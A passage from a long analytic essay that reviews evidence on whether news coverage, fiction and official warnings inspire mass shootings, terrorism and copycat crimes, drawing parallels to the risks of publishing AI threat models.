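| Mother Jones | 1999–2020 | 92 | 0.46 | 0.01 |

The Brady figure is hard to believe. If each shooting triggered 0.90 others, one original shooting would lead to ten in total, including itself, and nine-tenths of all the shootings in the database would be the result of contagion. The figure is probably so high because the model keeps the background rate constant. If shootings become more common over the years for some other reason, the model counts the increase as contagion. Boyd and Molyneux acknowledge that a changing background rate might work better, at least for the Mother Jones data, where 40% of the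 shootings fall in the last five years. Towers's 2015 analysis allowed the background rate to change.

A slow trend has less influence on the figures for the first two weeks. The Brady result for that period, 0.20, matches the figure implied by Towers's estimate for firearm killings. But the Mother Jones database, which focuses on indiscriminate attacks in public places, shows almost no contagion in the same period. These attacks receive the most national coverage, so if contagion spreads through news, they should show it most clearly. The estimate is very uncertain because it rests on only 92 cases, but it is the opposite of what the theory predicts.

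### Measuring the coverage itself

All these models infer contagion from the dates of attacks. Fox, Sanders and colleagues (2021), in *The Contagion of Mass Shootings*, also included news coverage. They treated public mass shootings since 2000 and news reports about them as two series, each of which could raise the rate of the other. According to The Trace, a news outlet that covers gun violence, they counted stories from more than a dozen major newspapers, several television news programmes and the Associated Press. Shootings led to sharp increases in coverage, especially in the first three days, but coverage had little effect on the number of shootings soon afterwards. They also found no strong tendency for one shooting to trigger another.

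This comes closer to testing the effect of publicity than the other studies do, and it counts against a large short-term effect. It is less informative about a small one, because public mass shootings are rare and nearly all receive heavy coverage, leaving few cases with little coverage for comparison. Jetter and Walker, who used natural disasters that drew news coverage away from shootings, did find that coverage led to more shootings.

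Lin, Fei and colleagues (2018), in *What have we learned from the time trend of mass shootings*, also found a link to coverage, but it may come from how they measured coverage. They counted online articles and posts about mass shootings between one attack and the next, and divided by the number of days between them. More daily coverage went with a shorter wait for the next shooting. But most coverage appears soon after an attack, so a longer wait would lower the daily average even if coverage had no effect. If a shooting produces 1,000 articles, nearly all in the first week, the daily average is 100 when the next shooting comes after ten days and 10 when it comes after 100 days.

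In *Modeling Perpetrators' Fate-to-Fate Contagion in Public Mass Shootings In The United States*, Diouane and Silver (2026) divided 200 shootings between 1966 and 2024 into 128 in which the attacker died at the scene and 72 in which the attacker survived. They estimated that each attack with a surviving perpetrator triggered 0.34 attacks in which the perpetrator died (0.09 to 0.81), after about 20 days. The effect in the opposite direction was close to zero. One explanation they offer is that arrests and trials keep survivors in the news, and that people who want similar fame would rather die than face the same scrutiny.

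The finding is consistent with a role for coverage, but the estimates are fragile. The method starts by assuming that each of these triggering effects is equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1, so it can't return an estimate of exactly zero. This assumption also pushes the estimates up when events are scarce. When Diouane and Silver looked only at shootings since 2000, the main estimate fell to 0.25, with a lower limit of 0.035. They regard the study as evidence about whether attackers choose to die, a decision that can take seconds, and not about whether attacks happen at all.

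### Why the results differ

Studies disagree partly because they define mass shootings differently. The Gun Violence Archive lists 2,669 in less than nine years, while the original Mother Jones list has 118 in nearly 38 years. The larger databases contain many gang shootings and family killings that never become national news. If news coverage causes the effect, including these incidents should make it look weaker. But including them also increases the sample, and they may cluster for other reasons. Definitions can't explain the dispute between Towers and Lankford, because both used the same killings.

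A more basic problem is that public attacks are rare. Diouane and Silver's data include 123 of them from 2000 to 2024, or about one every 73 days. If they occurred at random, about 21 would come within two weeks of the previous one. If each attack triggered an average of 0.1 others, with the 13-day average delay from Towers's model, that number would rise to about 26. Chance alone commonly shifts such a count by four, so researchers could easily miss the effect, even though it would account for about 12 attacks over the period. Null results on public shootings therefore don't rule out contagion of this size.

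Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and see imitation where attacks only share a cause. James Alan Fox told The Trace that outside forces such as economic conditions could influence shootings, and that school shootings happen only when school is in session. A model can allow for the school calendar, the day of the week and gradual trends, as Towers's did. A few weeks of political tension that provoke several people independently are much harder to allow for, because they produce almost the same pattern of dates as imitation.

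Mohiyeddini argues that the studies do not directly contradict one another, because a study of dates tests whether the overall rate of attacks rises, while a study of individual cases tests whether an earlier offender influenced a later one. A person who was already planning an attack may copy the clothing, target or timing of a famous one without adding to the total number of attacks. Towers's model can't identify which attackers were imitators. ASU News' *Researchers find mass killings, school shootings are contagious* quotes the comment that "we can never determine which particular shootings were inspired".

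Case studies have their own weakness. People drawn to violence also seek out stories about it, so an attacker's interest in an earlier killer may be a result of the intention to kill rather than its cause. Mohiyeddini would infer influence only if dated records, such as searches or messages, show that the person's ideas or plans changed after they saw the coverage, in a way their earlier state of mind doesn't explain. This standard comes from a theoretical paper about one rare kind of homicide, but the reasoning applies to other attacks.

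Imitation can also take much longer than these models allow. Diouane and Silver report that in a study of shooters who copied a particular role model, nearly 80% attacked more than a year after that person, and the average gap was about eight years. The man who attacked Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012 took inspiration from the shootings at Columbine in 1999 and Virginia Tech in 2007. A model that tests for a rise over two weeks counts such an attack as background. Extending the model to eight years would not solve the problem, because the influence of one famous attack would overlap with that of many others and with social changes during that time.

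## Natural experiments on news coverage of terrorism and shootings

Attacks cause news coverage, so the two will rise together even if coverage never encourages anyone. Other events can also affect both. If a terrorist leader releases a video announcing a wave of attacks, journalists report the threat, and attacks may follow that would have happened without the reports. Governments may also tighten security in response to the video, so few attacks may follow heavy coverage even if it encouraged some attackers.

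A natural experiment can get around this problem. *The effect of media attention on terrorism* (Jetter, 2017) bases one on natural disasters in the United States. When a storm hits Tennessee on the day of a bombing in Iraq, American newspapers have less room for the bombing, but the storm has no obvious effect on Iraqi militants' plans.

The method isolates the effect of coverage only if three assumptions hold. Disasters must displace news about attacks. The days on which they occur must not differ in other ways that affect terrorism, after controlling for the season and recent violence. Most importantly, disasters must influence later attacks only through the news. If a disaster also drew soldiers or police from their usual work, for instance, researchers would wrongly attribute the resulting change in attacks to coverage.

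### Terrorism in 201 countries

Jetter studied 61,132 attack days in 201 countries from 1970 to 2012. An attack day is a day when a given country suffered at least one terrorist attack. Jetter measured coverage as the number of New York Times articles that mentioned the country that day, minus the country's usual number.

On attack days without a US disaster, the country appeared in 1.03 more articles than usual and suffered 5.04 attacks over the following week. On attack days with a disaster, the figures were 0.37 articles and 3.84 attacks. Dividing the difference in attacks by the difference in coverage gives

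(5.04 − 3.84) / (1.03 − 0.37) = 1.20 / 0.66 ≈ 1.8 attacks per article

Some of this difference could arise because the mix of countries and attacks is different on disaster days. After Jetter controlled for the country, the type of attack, the number of deaths, recent attacks and the season, a disaster reduced coverage by about 0.36 articles and the number of later attacks by about 0.5. By these estimates, one more article corresponds to about 1.4 further attacks in the same country within a week, or roughly three casualties.

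The evidence is weaker than the number of attack days suggests, because the comparison relies on only 321 disasters, which overlapped with 2.5% of those days. Jetter also calculates the margins of error as if countries were independent, but a single disaster displaces news about every country attacked that day, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

The measure of coverage is also crude, because an article that mentions Iraq may be about an election or the price of oil. Countries already appeared in 0.61 more articles than usual on the day before an attack, and in 1.02 more on the day itself. Much of what the study counts as coverage of attacks was therefore probably other news from troubled countries.

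### Al-Qaeda on American television

A second study, *Terrorism and the Media* (Jetter, 2017), measures coverage of one group more directly. It examines 1,849 attacks by al-Qaeda and its affiliates between September 12, 2001 and the end of 2015, along with the share of news time that five American networks gave to segments mentioning al-Qaeda, bin Laden or 9/11. That share tended to fall when more people were dying in disasters around the world. One additional minute of al-Qaeda coverage in a 30-minute programme led to about one more attack in the next week.

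The result is less consistent across networks than this summary implies. Disasters did not predict al-Qaeda coverage on ABC, so the method gives no usable estimate there. They predicted it only weakly on CBS, and a test designed for such cases could not rule out an effect of zero. For CNN, the plausible range is from almost zero to nearly three additional attacks per minute of coverage.

The estimate also depends heavily on a few catastrophes. The worst day accounts for more than a fifth of disaster deaths in the 14-year sample. If al-Qaeda was quiet after one or two of the largest disasters for some other reason, the estimate could be much too high.

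Later versions of the study added newspapers and reached similar figures. *Mediated Terrorism* (2017) put the effect of average coverage at 1.2 to 2.3 attacks in the following week. The published version, *The inadvertent consequences of al-Qaeda news coverage* (Jetter, 2019), put it at 0.2 to 0.3 attacks a day over the next one to four weeks. The result came mainly from attacks in Iraq and types of attack that are easy to plan. This makes such a quick response more believable, since a group fighting an insurgency already has people and weapons ready. Coverage also increased Google searches for jihad and for al-Qaeda's magazine, although Jetter warns that these may reflect curiosity more than sympathy.

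### Mass shootings

*News coverage and mass shootings in the US* (Jetter and Walker, 2022) applied the method to mass shooters, who mostly act alone. The figures below come from an economics blog's 2022 summary of the same title. Mass shootings took place on 265 of the 4,383 days from 2006 to 2017, and ABC's evening news broadcast 490 segments about shootings. The disasters were 158 earthquakes, epidemics and volcanic eruptions in countries with at least 50,000 emigrants from the United States.

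Increasing shooting news by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity varies) raised the number of shootings by about 73% of a standard deviation. The effect disappeared after three or four weeks. But one standard deviation of shooting news is 0.389 segments a day, more than three times the average of 0.11, so even dropping every shooting segment on an average day would be a much smaller change than the one behind the 73% figure.

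Jetter and Walker then tried to work out why coverage had this effect. If it gave people the idea of killing, murders in general should have risen too, and they did not. If shooters wanted fame, they should have avoided the Olympics, the Super Bowl and other events that predictably dominate the news, but shootings were no rarer on those days. Shootings became more likely after the anniversaries of the deadliest shootings. Jetter and Walker concluded that the pattern fits behavioural contagion, in which people copy an act that the news has brought to mind.

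These tests don't settle the matter. The Olympics, Super Bowls and Academy Awards of those years took up about 125 days, on which chance alone would produce only about eight shootings, so even a considerable tendency to avoid those days would be hard to detect. A person who wants fame may also care more about being remembered than about that evening's news, and might choose an anniversary to be associated with a famous killer. Anniversaries might also change only the date of an attack that was already planned. The murder test is more informative, but only about a general increase in killing. Thousands of ordinary murders happen every year, so the test would miss an effect limited to a small group of people.

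### Direct effects and changes in timing

A disaster might reduce terrorism for reasons unrelated to news coverage. The al-Qaeda study counts disaster deaths anywhere in the world, including in countries where the group operated, and an earthquake there can disrupt an attack by blocking roads. This is unlikely to explain much of the result, because more than four-fifths of the attacks took place in Yemen and Iraq. The worldwide study largely avoids the problem by using disasters in the United States and excluding attacks there.

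Jetter also checked countries that suffered an attack the day before or the day after a US disaster. If disasters reduced terrorism directly, those countries should also have had fewer attacks afterwards, but they did not. The same check helps rule out a problem with the data. The list of attacks came from the Global Terrorism Database, which relies heavily on news reports and so might have missed some attacks in busy news weeks. Such gaps should also have affected countries attacked a day earlier or later. Later attacks fell only in countries attacked on the same day as a disaster, which is good evidence that news coverage played a part.

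Disasters are better suited to this design than events that terrorists can foresee. During football World Cups, attacks worldwide fell from 7.9 to 6.4 a day, which Jetter takes as a sign that terrorists adjust their plans to the tournament.

Coverage might also change only the timing of attacks. A group that would get little attention this week may wait until next month, so publicity would bring attacks forward without increasing the total. Jetter looked for a later catch-up in the worldwide data, for up to 60 days, and found none. But a disaster prevents only about half an attack. A country with five attacks a week would have more than 30 during the catch-up period, so an extra half an attack would be very hard to notice.

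For al-Qaeda, by contrast, the estimated effect is far too large to come from one minute of television. Jetter estimates that one more minute of CNN coverage on a single day led to about 11 additional attacks between 15 and 60 days later, when al-Qaeda carried out only about 16 attacks in an average period of that length. An increase of this size counts against rescheduling, but it suggests that the largest disasters coincided with lasting changes in al-Qaeda's activity, or that they displaced news about the group for much longer than a day.

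### Why the figures cannot be multiplied

The estimate of 1.4 more attacks per additional article comes from disasters that changed coverage by about a third of an article, and the study's design does not show that a thirtieth article has the same effect as the first. If it did, 30 additional articles after a major attack would produce about 41 more attacks in the same country within a week. In Jetter's data, 99% of attack days were followed by 36 or fewer attacks from all causes over the next week.

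Adding up different outlets causes another error. The table uses the al-Qaeda estimates for the four networks on which disasters predicted coverage.

| Network | Average share of news about al-Qaeda | Further attacks per additional minute in 30 | Further attacks in the next week at average coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 4.6% | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| NBC | 5.0% | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| CBS | 5.1% | 0.9 | 1.4 |
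| Fox News | 2.0% | 1.8 | 1.1 |

Added together, the estimates for each network would account for six attacks a week, but al-Qaeda carried out an average of 2.5. The networks tend to cover the group at the same time, so each estimate partly reflects the other networks' coverage.

Coverage on different days overlaps in the same way. Jetter calculates that, if the estimate is taken literally, average coverage caused 40% to 80% of al-Qaeda's attacks. That calculation attributes attacks over a week to one day of news. If the news on each of the seven days had the same effect, CNN alone would account for 14 attacks a week. The estimate must therefore combine the effects of several days of lost coverage, or be too high for some other reason.

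The results also apply only to stories that a disaster can push out of the news. Editors may drop a report on a minor bombing when an earthquake strikes, but they would keep an attack on the scale of 9/11. Jetter writes in The Global Coalition's *Does media attention encourage terrorism and facilitate recruitment?* that "if we cover terrorism less, we see fewer attacks." The evidence supports this for small, unexpected reductions. If news organisations permanently cut their coverage, terrorists would notice, and some might turn to deadlier attacks to get it back.

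### Results without disasters

Researchers find the large effects only when they use disasters to isolate the effect of coverage. In an ordinary regression on the worldwide data, Jetter found that it took more than 20 additional articles to account for one attack, and that relationship was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Similarly, in *The Effect of Media Coverage on Mass Shootings*, an early version of the shootings study, Jetter and Walker (2018) found no relationship between ABC coverage and later shootings until they used deaths from wildfires and extreme temperatures to isolate the effect. The resulting estimate implied that coverage explained 55% of mass shootings, or 32% if they left out 2016.

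An ordinary regression might plausibly miss a real effect. Counting mentions of a country is a noisy measure of news about attacks, and noise makes relationships look weaker than they are, which the disaster method can correct. Police may also be more alert when shootings are in the news for other reasons. But to explain the gap between the two methods' results, these problems would have to hide almost all of a very large effect, and a flaw in the disaster method could produce the same gap.

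Fox and colleagues found little short-term effect of coverage, but they didn't use disasters or any other outside source of variation, so their null result could have the same causes as the null results of the ordinary regressions. They also examined only public shootings, whereas the 2022 study's data include killings within families. Walker told The Trace that different findings are not very surprising when samples and methods differ. The 2022 study, however, relied on one evening programme, while Fox and colleagues measured coverage across many outlets. Their result is a good reason to doubt that coverage has an effect as large as the disaster studies suggest.

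Beckmann, Dewenter and Thomas (2017), in *Can News Draw Blood?*, found mixed results for terrorism. They used nearly 1.8 million news items from nine television programmes in three countries between 2001 and 2013. Human analysts had classified the items by topic. The study measured coverage as the share of items about terrorism, because terrorists compete with other news for a programme's limited time. It then tested whether past coverage and past attacks together predicted terrorism better than past attacks alone.

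Over periods of up to 12 weeks, coverage helped predict the number of deaths but not the number of attacks. In monthly data, it also helped predict the number of attacks once the model included at least three months of past coverage. Beckmann and colleagues suggest that groups competing for attention can quickly make already planned attacks deadlier, but need longer to organise new ones. The monthly result for the number of attacks is weak, mostly significant only at the lenient 10% level. These results also don't prove that coverage caused the violence, since a worsening war could increase both coverage and later deaths.

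The weekly result conflicts with Jetter's finding that attacks become more frequent within days. Part of the difference may arise because Beckmann and colleagues totaled terrorism worldwide, while Jetter followed the country that had just been attacked. A local increase could easily go unnoticed in a worldwide total.

Based on the disaster studies, additional coverage probably encourages some attacks, especially by groups that can act quickly. The studies can't reliably estimate how many.

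### From real attacks to AI threat models

Unlike a threat model of a hypothetical attack, coverage of a real attack gives a terrorist group an audience for its cause and shows other people that someone was willing to attack and how the public reacted.

The people who responded to coverage were also better prepared to attack than most readers of a threat model. Al-Qaeda in Iraq already had members, weapons and familiar methods, so more attention could lead to another attack within days. Someone who first got the idea from a threat model might need months to prepare, and a study that counts attacks over the next few weeks would miss an attack that took that long.

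News of an actual AI-enabled attack would be a closer match, particularly if the method were cheap and easy to repeat. Researchers would still need many attacks and many chance interruptions in coverage to use this design.

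## Films, novels and television as sources of attack ideas

Fiction, like a threat model but unlike news, can describe an attack that nobody has carried out. People have worried for about 300 years that fiction inspires crime. Surette cites a 1728 pamphlet claiming that an honest young man became a highway robber after seeing *The Beggar's Opera*. Most of the evidence still consists of individual cases, and one of the best documented began with a television film.

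### The Doomsday Flight

On December 13, 1966, the American network NBC broadcast *The Doomsday Flight*, a thriller written by Rod Serling, the creator of *The Twilight Zone*. A man telephones an airline, says that a bomb on one of its planes will explode if the plane descends below a certain altitude, and demands money. He dies without getting it, and the pilot lands safely at Denver, a mile above sea level.

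SlashFilm's *How The Twilight Zone's Rod Serling Accidentally Started A Bomb Threat Epidemic* says that the first bomb threat came while the film was still on the air, and that airlines received eight in six days. The New York Times linked the film to bomb scares on December 16, so the connection was made at the time, but the count of eight comes from a 1980s book about Serling's work.

In *The Power of Social Modeling*, VanDeVelde (1999) reports a similar figure from a lecture by the psychologist Albert Bandura, who said that attempts to extort money with threats of altitude-sensitive bombs rose eightfold after the broadcast. Neither account gives the usual number of threats, so it is hard to judge whether the increase could have been chance. If threats arrived independently and airlines normally received one every six days, the chance of eight or more in six days would be about 1 in 100,000.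 If they normally received five every six days, it would be about 13%.

The most famous imitation came more than four years later. On May 26, 1971, a caller who used the name Mr Brown falsely told Qantas that there was a bomb of this kind on a flight from Sydney to Hong Kong. He had left a real bomb in a locker at Sydney airport to show that he was serious. The National Film and Sound Archive of Australia says that the plane, with 128 people on board, circled Sydney for more than five hours before low fuel led Qantas to pay. The ransom was 500,000 Australian dollars, which American accounts convert to 560,000 US dollars.

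*Censorship of Skyjacked (1972)*, a history of an Australian film ban, reproduces newspaper reports of Peter Macari's extortion case. A witness testified that he and Macari had watched a film about an aircraft together in March 1971, and that Macari had said something like "that would be a good way to make money". The judge who sentenced Macari to 15 years in prison said that Macari had apparently got the idea from *The Doomsday Flight* but had added his own cunning and initiative.

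This is unusually good evidence that a film influenced a crime, but it doesn't show that Macari would have avoided crime without the film. The Sydney Morning Herald reported that police were inclined to believe he was already considering a bomb extortion when he saw the film that March. He might also have seen it in 1970, when a Sydney station showed it.

News reports could have influenced him too. The Press' *Airline Foils Hoaxer* (1970) reports that Western Airlines had paid $25,000 to a hoaxer that August, and that Pan American had pretended to pay $100,000 two weeks later. The report doesn't mention the film, although airline officials later said the Western threat followed its plot. The caller in the film gets nothing, but anyone who read about Western knew an airline had paid. Holden's hijacking study found that only successful hijackings led to more attempts, which suggests this difference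 could matter a great deal.

In August 1971, the US Federal Aviation Administration asked 500 television stations in 150 cities not to show the film. The agency's head, John Shaffer, wrote that anonymous bomb threats to local airlines rose significantly each time it aired. The agency couldn't order stations to comply, and SlashFilm says that only 20 replied that they would stop showing it. But the agency expected the distributor to withdraw the film from the packages it sold to stations.

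Shaffer's claim could have been stronger evidence than the Qantas case. If stations in different cities showed the film on different dates, and threats rose each time only in the city where it had just aired, a national trend would not explain the pattern. But the newspaper reports give no counts by city or date. Airlines may also have been more likely to report a call, and journalists to write about it, once they expected imitators.

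Australia went further in 1972 and banned *Skyjacked*, a film about a hijacking, for seven months. The pilots who asked for the ban cited the Qantas extortion. But the novel the film was based on was already on sale in Australia and had sold more than 6,000 copies, so the ban meant fewer people came across the idea, but it was still available.

Nearly all the known imitators of *The Doomsday Flight* made threats without planting bombs on planes. A threat requires only a telephone, so many more people can imitate that part of the plot. Hoaxers did much the same after publicity about anthrax. Bandura notes in *Social Cognitive Theory of Mass Communication* that people take up simple innovations more readily than difficult ones. Hoaxes can still be dangerous. The Qantas pilot told the court that he had landed with six minutes of fuel left.

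The film may also have given airlines the idea of landing at a high-altitude airport. In August 1971 a British jumbo jet with 380 passengers landed at Denver after a similar threat, as the plane does in the film. An airline might have thought of this anyway, but anyone who had seen the film would already have known to do it.

### What counts as a copycat crime

Surette counts a crime as a copycat only if a similar one appeared in the media first, the portrayal contained something that encourages imitation, and the later offender saw the portrayal and used major elements of it.

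Surette quotes a satirical article to show how misleading a resemblance between crimes can be. In the article, police believe that modern liquor-store robbers are all imitating a thief from 1822, because they too demand money and flee.

Macari's crime meets the criteria because the film shaped its form, whether or not he would have committed some other extortion without it. The criteria are much harder to apply to the anonymous callers of 1966. Some may have watched the film, some may only have read about the first threats, and others may have been influenced by neither.

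In Surette's surveys, about a quarter of adult offenders say they have attempted a copycat crime, many of them as teenagers. The share of crimes that are copies could be much smaller. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 offenders have each committed 20 crimes, and that 25 of them copied one crime each. Then 25 of the 2,000 crimes are copies, or just over 1%.

The answers may also be unreliable, because an offender may blame a film to seem less responsible or may not remember where an idea came from. Because the surveys cover only offenders, they can't show how likely a typical viewer is to copy a crime.

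### Why people copy methods more often than motives

Surette's earlier conclusion that the media affect technique more than motivation fits what psychologists know about imitation. In *Aggression* (1973), Bandura describes an experiment in which children watched a film of someone behaving aggressively in unfamiliar ways. Some saw the person rewarded, others saw the person punished, and the rest saw no consequences. The children who had seen punishment imitated less of the behaviour. But all three groups had learned about the same amount, because the differences disappeared when the experimenters offered rewards for reproducing it.

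A viewer can learn a method without wanting to use it, and may remember it if their circumstances change. An unhappy ending therefore offers limited protection against imitation. The extortionist in *The Doomsday Flight* fails and dies, which might discourage some viewers, but they still learn how the scheme works. Someone who already wants money may decide that the plan was good and that the character was just unlucky.

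A film can suggest a method more easily than it can create a motive. Bandura argues that unusual behaviour typically results from a particular combination of causes and would not occur if any one of them were absent. For example, someone might need money, be willing to threaten strangers, expect to escape and know of a suitable method. A film can easily supply the method, but the other causes mostly come from the person's life.

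In the 1999 lecture, Bandura said the *Doomsday Flight* extortions would not have happened without television. This could be true even if the film supplied only the method, provided the offenders would not have found another. That is a strong assumption for someone like Macari, who may already have been planning an extortion.

Sometimes the media do supply much of the motive. Surette describes "ghost riding", in which people climb out of a moving car and dance on or beside it, often while a friend films. A rap song and online videos helped spread the practice across the United States, which led to thousands of traffic offences and a few deaths. Method substitution is an unlikely explanation here, because the attraction was the performance and the audience, and most of these people would presumably not have committed some other traffic offence instead.

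*How fictional violence shapes the actions of copycat offenders* (Petrova, 2026) describes a recent study of more serious crimes, published in the journal *Deviant Behavior*. Lucas Rogers and colleagues at the University of Huddersfield searched for news articles about crimes inspired by films, television or video games. They found 55 articles covering 30 offenders and 39 crimes, mostly murders and attempted murders. The television series *Dexter*, about a serial killer, was linked to 11 cases.

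Of the 30 offenders, all of whom journalists had described as imitators, 12 directly copied aspects of the fiction and six departed entirely from their character's usual methods. Some gave up on elaborate procedures because they were too difficult to copy, probably for lack of time or specialised knowledge.

The study can't show how often fiction leads to violence, because the researchers selected cases that the press had already linked to fiction and had no comparison group of similar offenders or viewers. News outlets may also exaggerate such links because they attract readers. Six of the offenders had a documented history of mental illness, six had a history of drug use, and in six cases a family dispute immediately preceded the violence. These figures are consistent with fiction adding to other causes, but a sample of 30 without a comparison group can't establish how much it adds.

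### The Turner Diaries

A story that also tells readers why they should attack might have a stronger effect. *The Turner Diaries*, a 1978 novel by the neo-Nazi leader William Luther Pierce, depicts a violent racist revolution in the United States. In *The Turner Legacy* (2016), the extremism researcher J. M. Berger links the novel to more than 200 murders. The 1995 bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City accounts for 168 of these deaths, so the total depends heavily on how much the novel contributed to that one attack.

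The bomber, Timothy McVeigh, certainly knew the book. He had sold copies at gun shows, he had pages from it in his car when police arrested him, and his attack resembled one in the story. But he said he was taking revenge for the deaths at Waco, Texas, in 1993, when federal agents besieged a religious group. He had read the novel years before that, so it could not have given him this grievance, though it may have influenced what he thought he should do about it.

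The novel also influenced how extremists organised. In 1983 white supremacists formed a group that became known as the Order, after a secret elite in the book. The group robbed armoured cars to fund a revolution and murdered a Jewish radio host, Alan Berg. Its founder was already active in the racist movement, so the novel probably did more to give him a plan than to radicalise him.

Berger explains the book's influence by comparing it with earlier racist dystopian novels, which had much less lasting impact. Pierce kept the ideology simple, spent less time on why readers should identify with the movement than on what its members should do, and repeatedly called for action. If Berger is right, ideology contributed less by persuading sceptics than by making violence seem like a reasonable next step to people who already agreed.

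Serling's plot for *The Doomsday Flight* contained a way to make money, but any viewer who imitated it had to supply the motive. Pierce's plot presented individual attacks as part of a struggle that would eventually succeed, which could make an attack seem worthwhile even to someone who expected to die. A neutral description of the same attacks would lack that encouragement.

But a comparison of a few novels can't isolate the effect of their content. Pierce led an extremist organisation, and sympathisers passed his book to people who were likely to agree with it. An equally persuasive novel without such a network might have reached few potential attackers. And an attacker may have obtained the book, or become interested in earlier killers, because they had already decided to use violence.

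### Violent films and same-day assaults

If violent fiction commonly inspired violence, crime might rise when large audiences watch violent films. Gordon Dahl and Stefano DellaVigna tested this in *Does Movie Violence Increase Violent Crime?* (2009). They compared the number of assaults in the United States between 1995 and 2004 on days when violent films had larger and smaller cinema audiences.

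Dahl and DellaVigna found that for every additional million people who watched a violent film on a given day, violent crime fell by 1.1% to 1.3% between 6 p.m. and midnight, and by an even larger percentage in the six hours after midnight. They estimated that violent films prevented almost 1,000 assaults on an average weekend, and found no sign of an increase over the following three weeks.

Dahl and DellaVigna attribute the result mainly to how people spend their time. Violent films attract people who are more likely than average to commit assault, and they are unlikely to do so while sitting in a cinema. They also seem to drink less alcohol that evening, which would explain why assaults remained lower after the film ended. The film's content could still make some viewers more aggressive, as laboratory experiments suggest, but this effect would have to be smaller than the reduction in assaults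 from keeping them occupied.

This is strong evidence against a large, immediate increase in ordinary violence, but much weaker evidence about rare imitation. Suppose that a film draws 10 million viewers, prevents 1,000 assaults on its opening weekend and inspires two people to attempt murder over the next year. The study would correctly show that assaults fell, but the two additional crimes would be too few to detect in the daily totals, even if researchers followed the audience for the whole year.

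Dahl and DellaVigna also examined only three weeks, which can miss crimes that need preparation. Macari carried out his extortion nine weeks after he watched the film in his van, and McVeigh attacked years after reading *The Turner Diaries*.

A count of crimes also gives every assault the same weight. A thousand fewer fights would easily outweigh a few hoax calls, but not an attack that killed 168 people. And the benefit depends on people going to the cinema instead of drinking, so it doesn't extend to someone who reads a novel or a technical report at home on a weekday afternoon.

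### WarGames and computer security

Fiction can also reach people able to improve defences. In June 1983 President Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, a new film in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. A few days later, he asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like this could really happen. Vessey looked into it and reported a week later that the problem was much worse than the president thought. Fred Kaplan tells the story in *Dark Territory* (2016), a history of cyber war.

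In September 1984 Reagan signed NSDD-145, a national security directive that gave the National Security Agency a leading role in securing government computers and communications. Many members of Congress objected to giving an intelligence agency so much authority over civilian systems, and a 1987 law transferred responsibility for most of those systems to the National Bureau of Standards.

Specialists had known about the danger for years. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, had warned in 1967 that computers shared over communication lines would be hard to secure. The screenwriters of *WarGames* consulted him. The film added little technical knowledge to what Ware had published, but it got the president's attention. Without it, officials who were already worried might eventually have obtained a similar directive, though probably not so soon.

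*WarGames* also influenced legislators. A 1984 House committee report on the first federal computer-crime law described the film as a realistic portrayal of how a personal computer could dial into other machines.

*WarGames* may also have encouraged some young people to try hacking, but it can't have given the idea to the 414s, the most famous supposed example. The 414s were a group of young people from Milwaukee who broke into computers at Los Alamos National Laboratory and a New York cancer centre. Journalists compared the film with the group in the summer of 1983, but its members had started breaking into computers before the film came out.

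## Official warnings and scares that reached attackers and hoaxers

Official warnings about attacks that have not happened are a closer precedent for AI threat models than most news or fiction, because people have more reason to believe a defence secretary than a screenwriter. In the late 1990s, some of these warnings reached al-Qaeda's leaders.

### Zawahiri's message

In November 1997 the US defence secretary, William Cohen, held up a bag of sugar on television and said that that much anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the population. On April 15, 1999, al-Qaeda's deputy leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, wrote to the head of its military committee, Muhammad Atef, about a book he was reading on such weapons. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of Bioterrorism* (Leitenberg, 2009) quotes Zawahiri as writing that "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them", which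 he said the enemy did by repeatedly expressing concern that the weapons were simple to make from easily available materials.

The message became public because a journalist, Alan Cullison, bought two computers in Kabul after the American invasion of 2001. The seller said they came from Atef's office. Other files showed that al-Qaeda had started a chemical and biological weapons programme in May 1999, with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000.

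Zawahiri thought finding a specialist would be the fastest and cheapest approach. The first, a Pakistani microbiologist, failed to obtain what the group needed and complained about the lack of money, and Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. A former Malaysian army captain with a bachelor's degree took over, but al-Qaeda had to abandon its laboratory when US-led forces invaded. Leitenberg calls the work "incompetent in the extreme" and says the group never acquired a disease-causing strain of anthrax. A US commission on intelligence concluded in 2005 that the programme had got further than Leitenberg describes, but al-Qaeda never produced a usable weapon.

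The message is unusually good evidence that warnings can attract an attacker's attention, because the man who oversaw the programme wrote it privately, a few weeks before the work began. But he didn't say which warnings he meant. Cohen's broadcast is plausibly one of them. A photograph of Cohen with the sugar was reportedly found in Afghanistan, though this is unconfirmed. Zawahiri may also have emphasised the enemy's fear to win Atef's support for the project.

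The warnings probably helped to direct al-Qaeda's existing ambition for weapons of mass destruction towards biology, which makes them an example of Bostrom's attention hazard. They cannot explain the ambition itself. The group tried to buy uranium in Sudan in 1993 or 1994, and Osama bin Laden called acquiring weapons of mass destruction a religious duty in December 1998. Zawahiri's Egyptian organisation, which had more technical expertise, had joined forces with al-Qaeda earlier that year.

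### The Tokyo attack as a rival explanation

George Tenet, who directed the CIA at the time, gives a different account in his 2007 memoir. He writes that al-Qaeda became interested in weapons of mass destruction after Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, released a nerve agent in the Tokyo subway in March 1995 and killed 13 people. If Tenet is right, al-Qaeda got the idea from a real attack, and American officials are less responsible.

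Tenet had access to secret intelligence, but he was writing years later, so Zawahiri's message is better evidence of what Zawahiri believed in 1999. The two accounts are also compatible. The Tokyo attack alarmed American officials too, and they warned about terrorism with such weapons partly because of it. Al-Qaeda could have noticed the attack first and become interested in biological weapons only when Americans kept talking about them.

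Aum had trained scientists and hundreds of millions of dollars, yet its attempts at biological weapons failed completely, and its chemical attack killed far fewer people than it might have. Anyone who studied the cult closely would have learned that these weapons are hard to make. American warnings, however, suggested that they were easy to make, and Zawahiri repeated this to Atef. Zawahiri's tiny budget suggests that he may have believed it. If so, the exaggeration encouraged al-Qaeda to try but also led it to underestimate the work involved.

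The programme does not seem to have saved lives by distracting al-Qaeda from other attacks. The group had bombed two US embassies in 1998, killing hundreds, and carried out the September 11 attacks in 2001 while the anthrax work was under way. The few thousand dollars involved were too little to divert it from such attacks.

### Leitenberg's case against alarm

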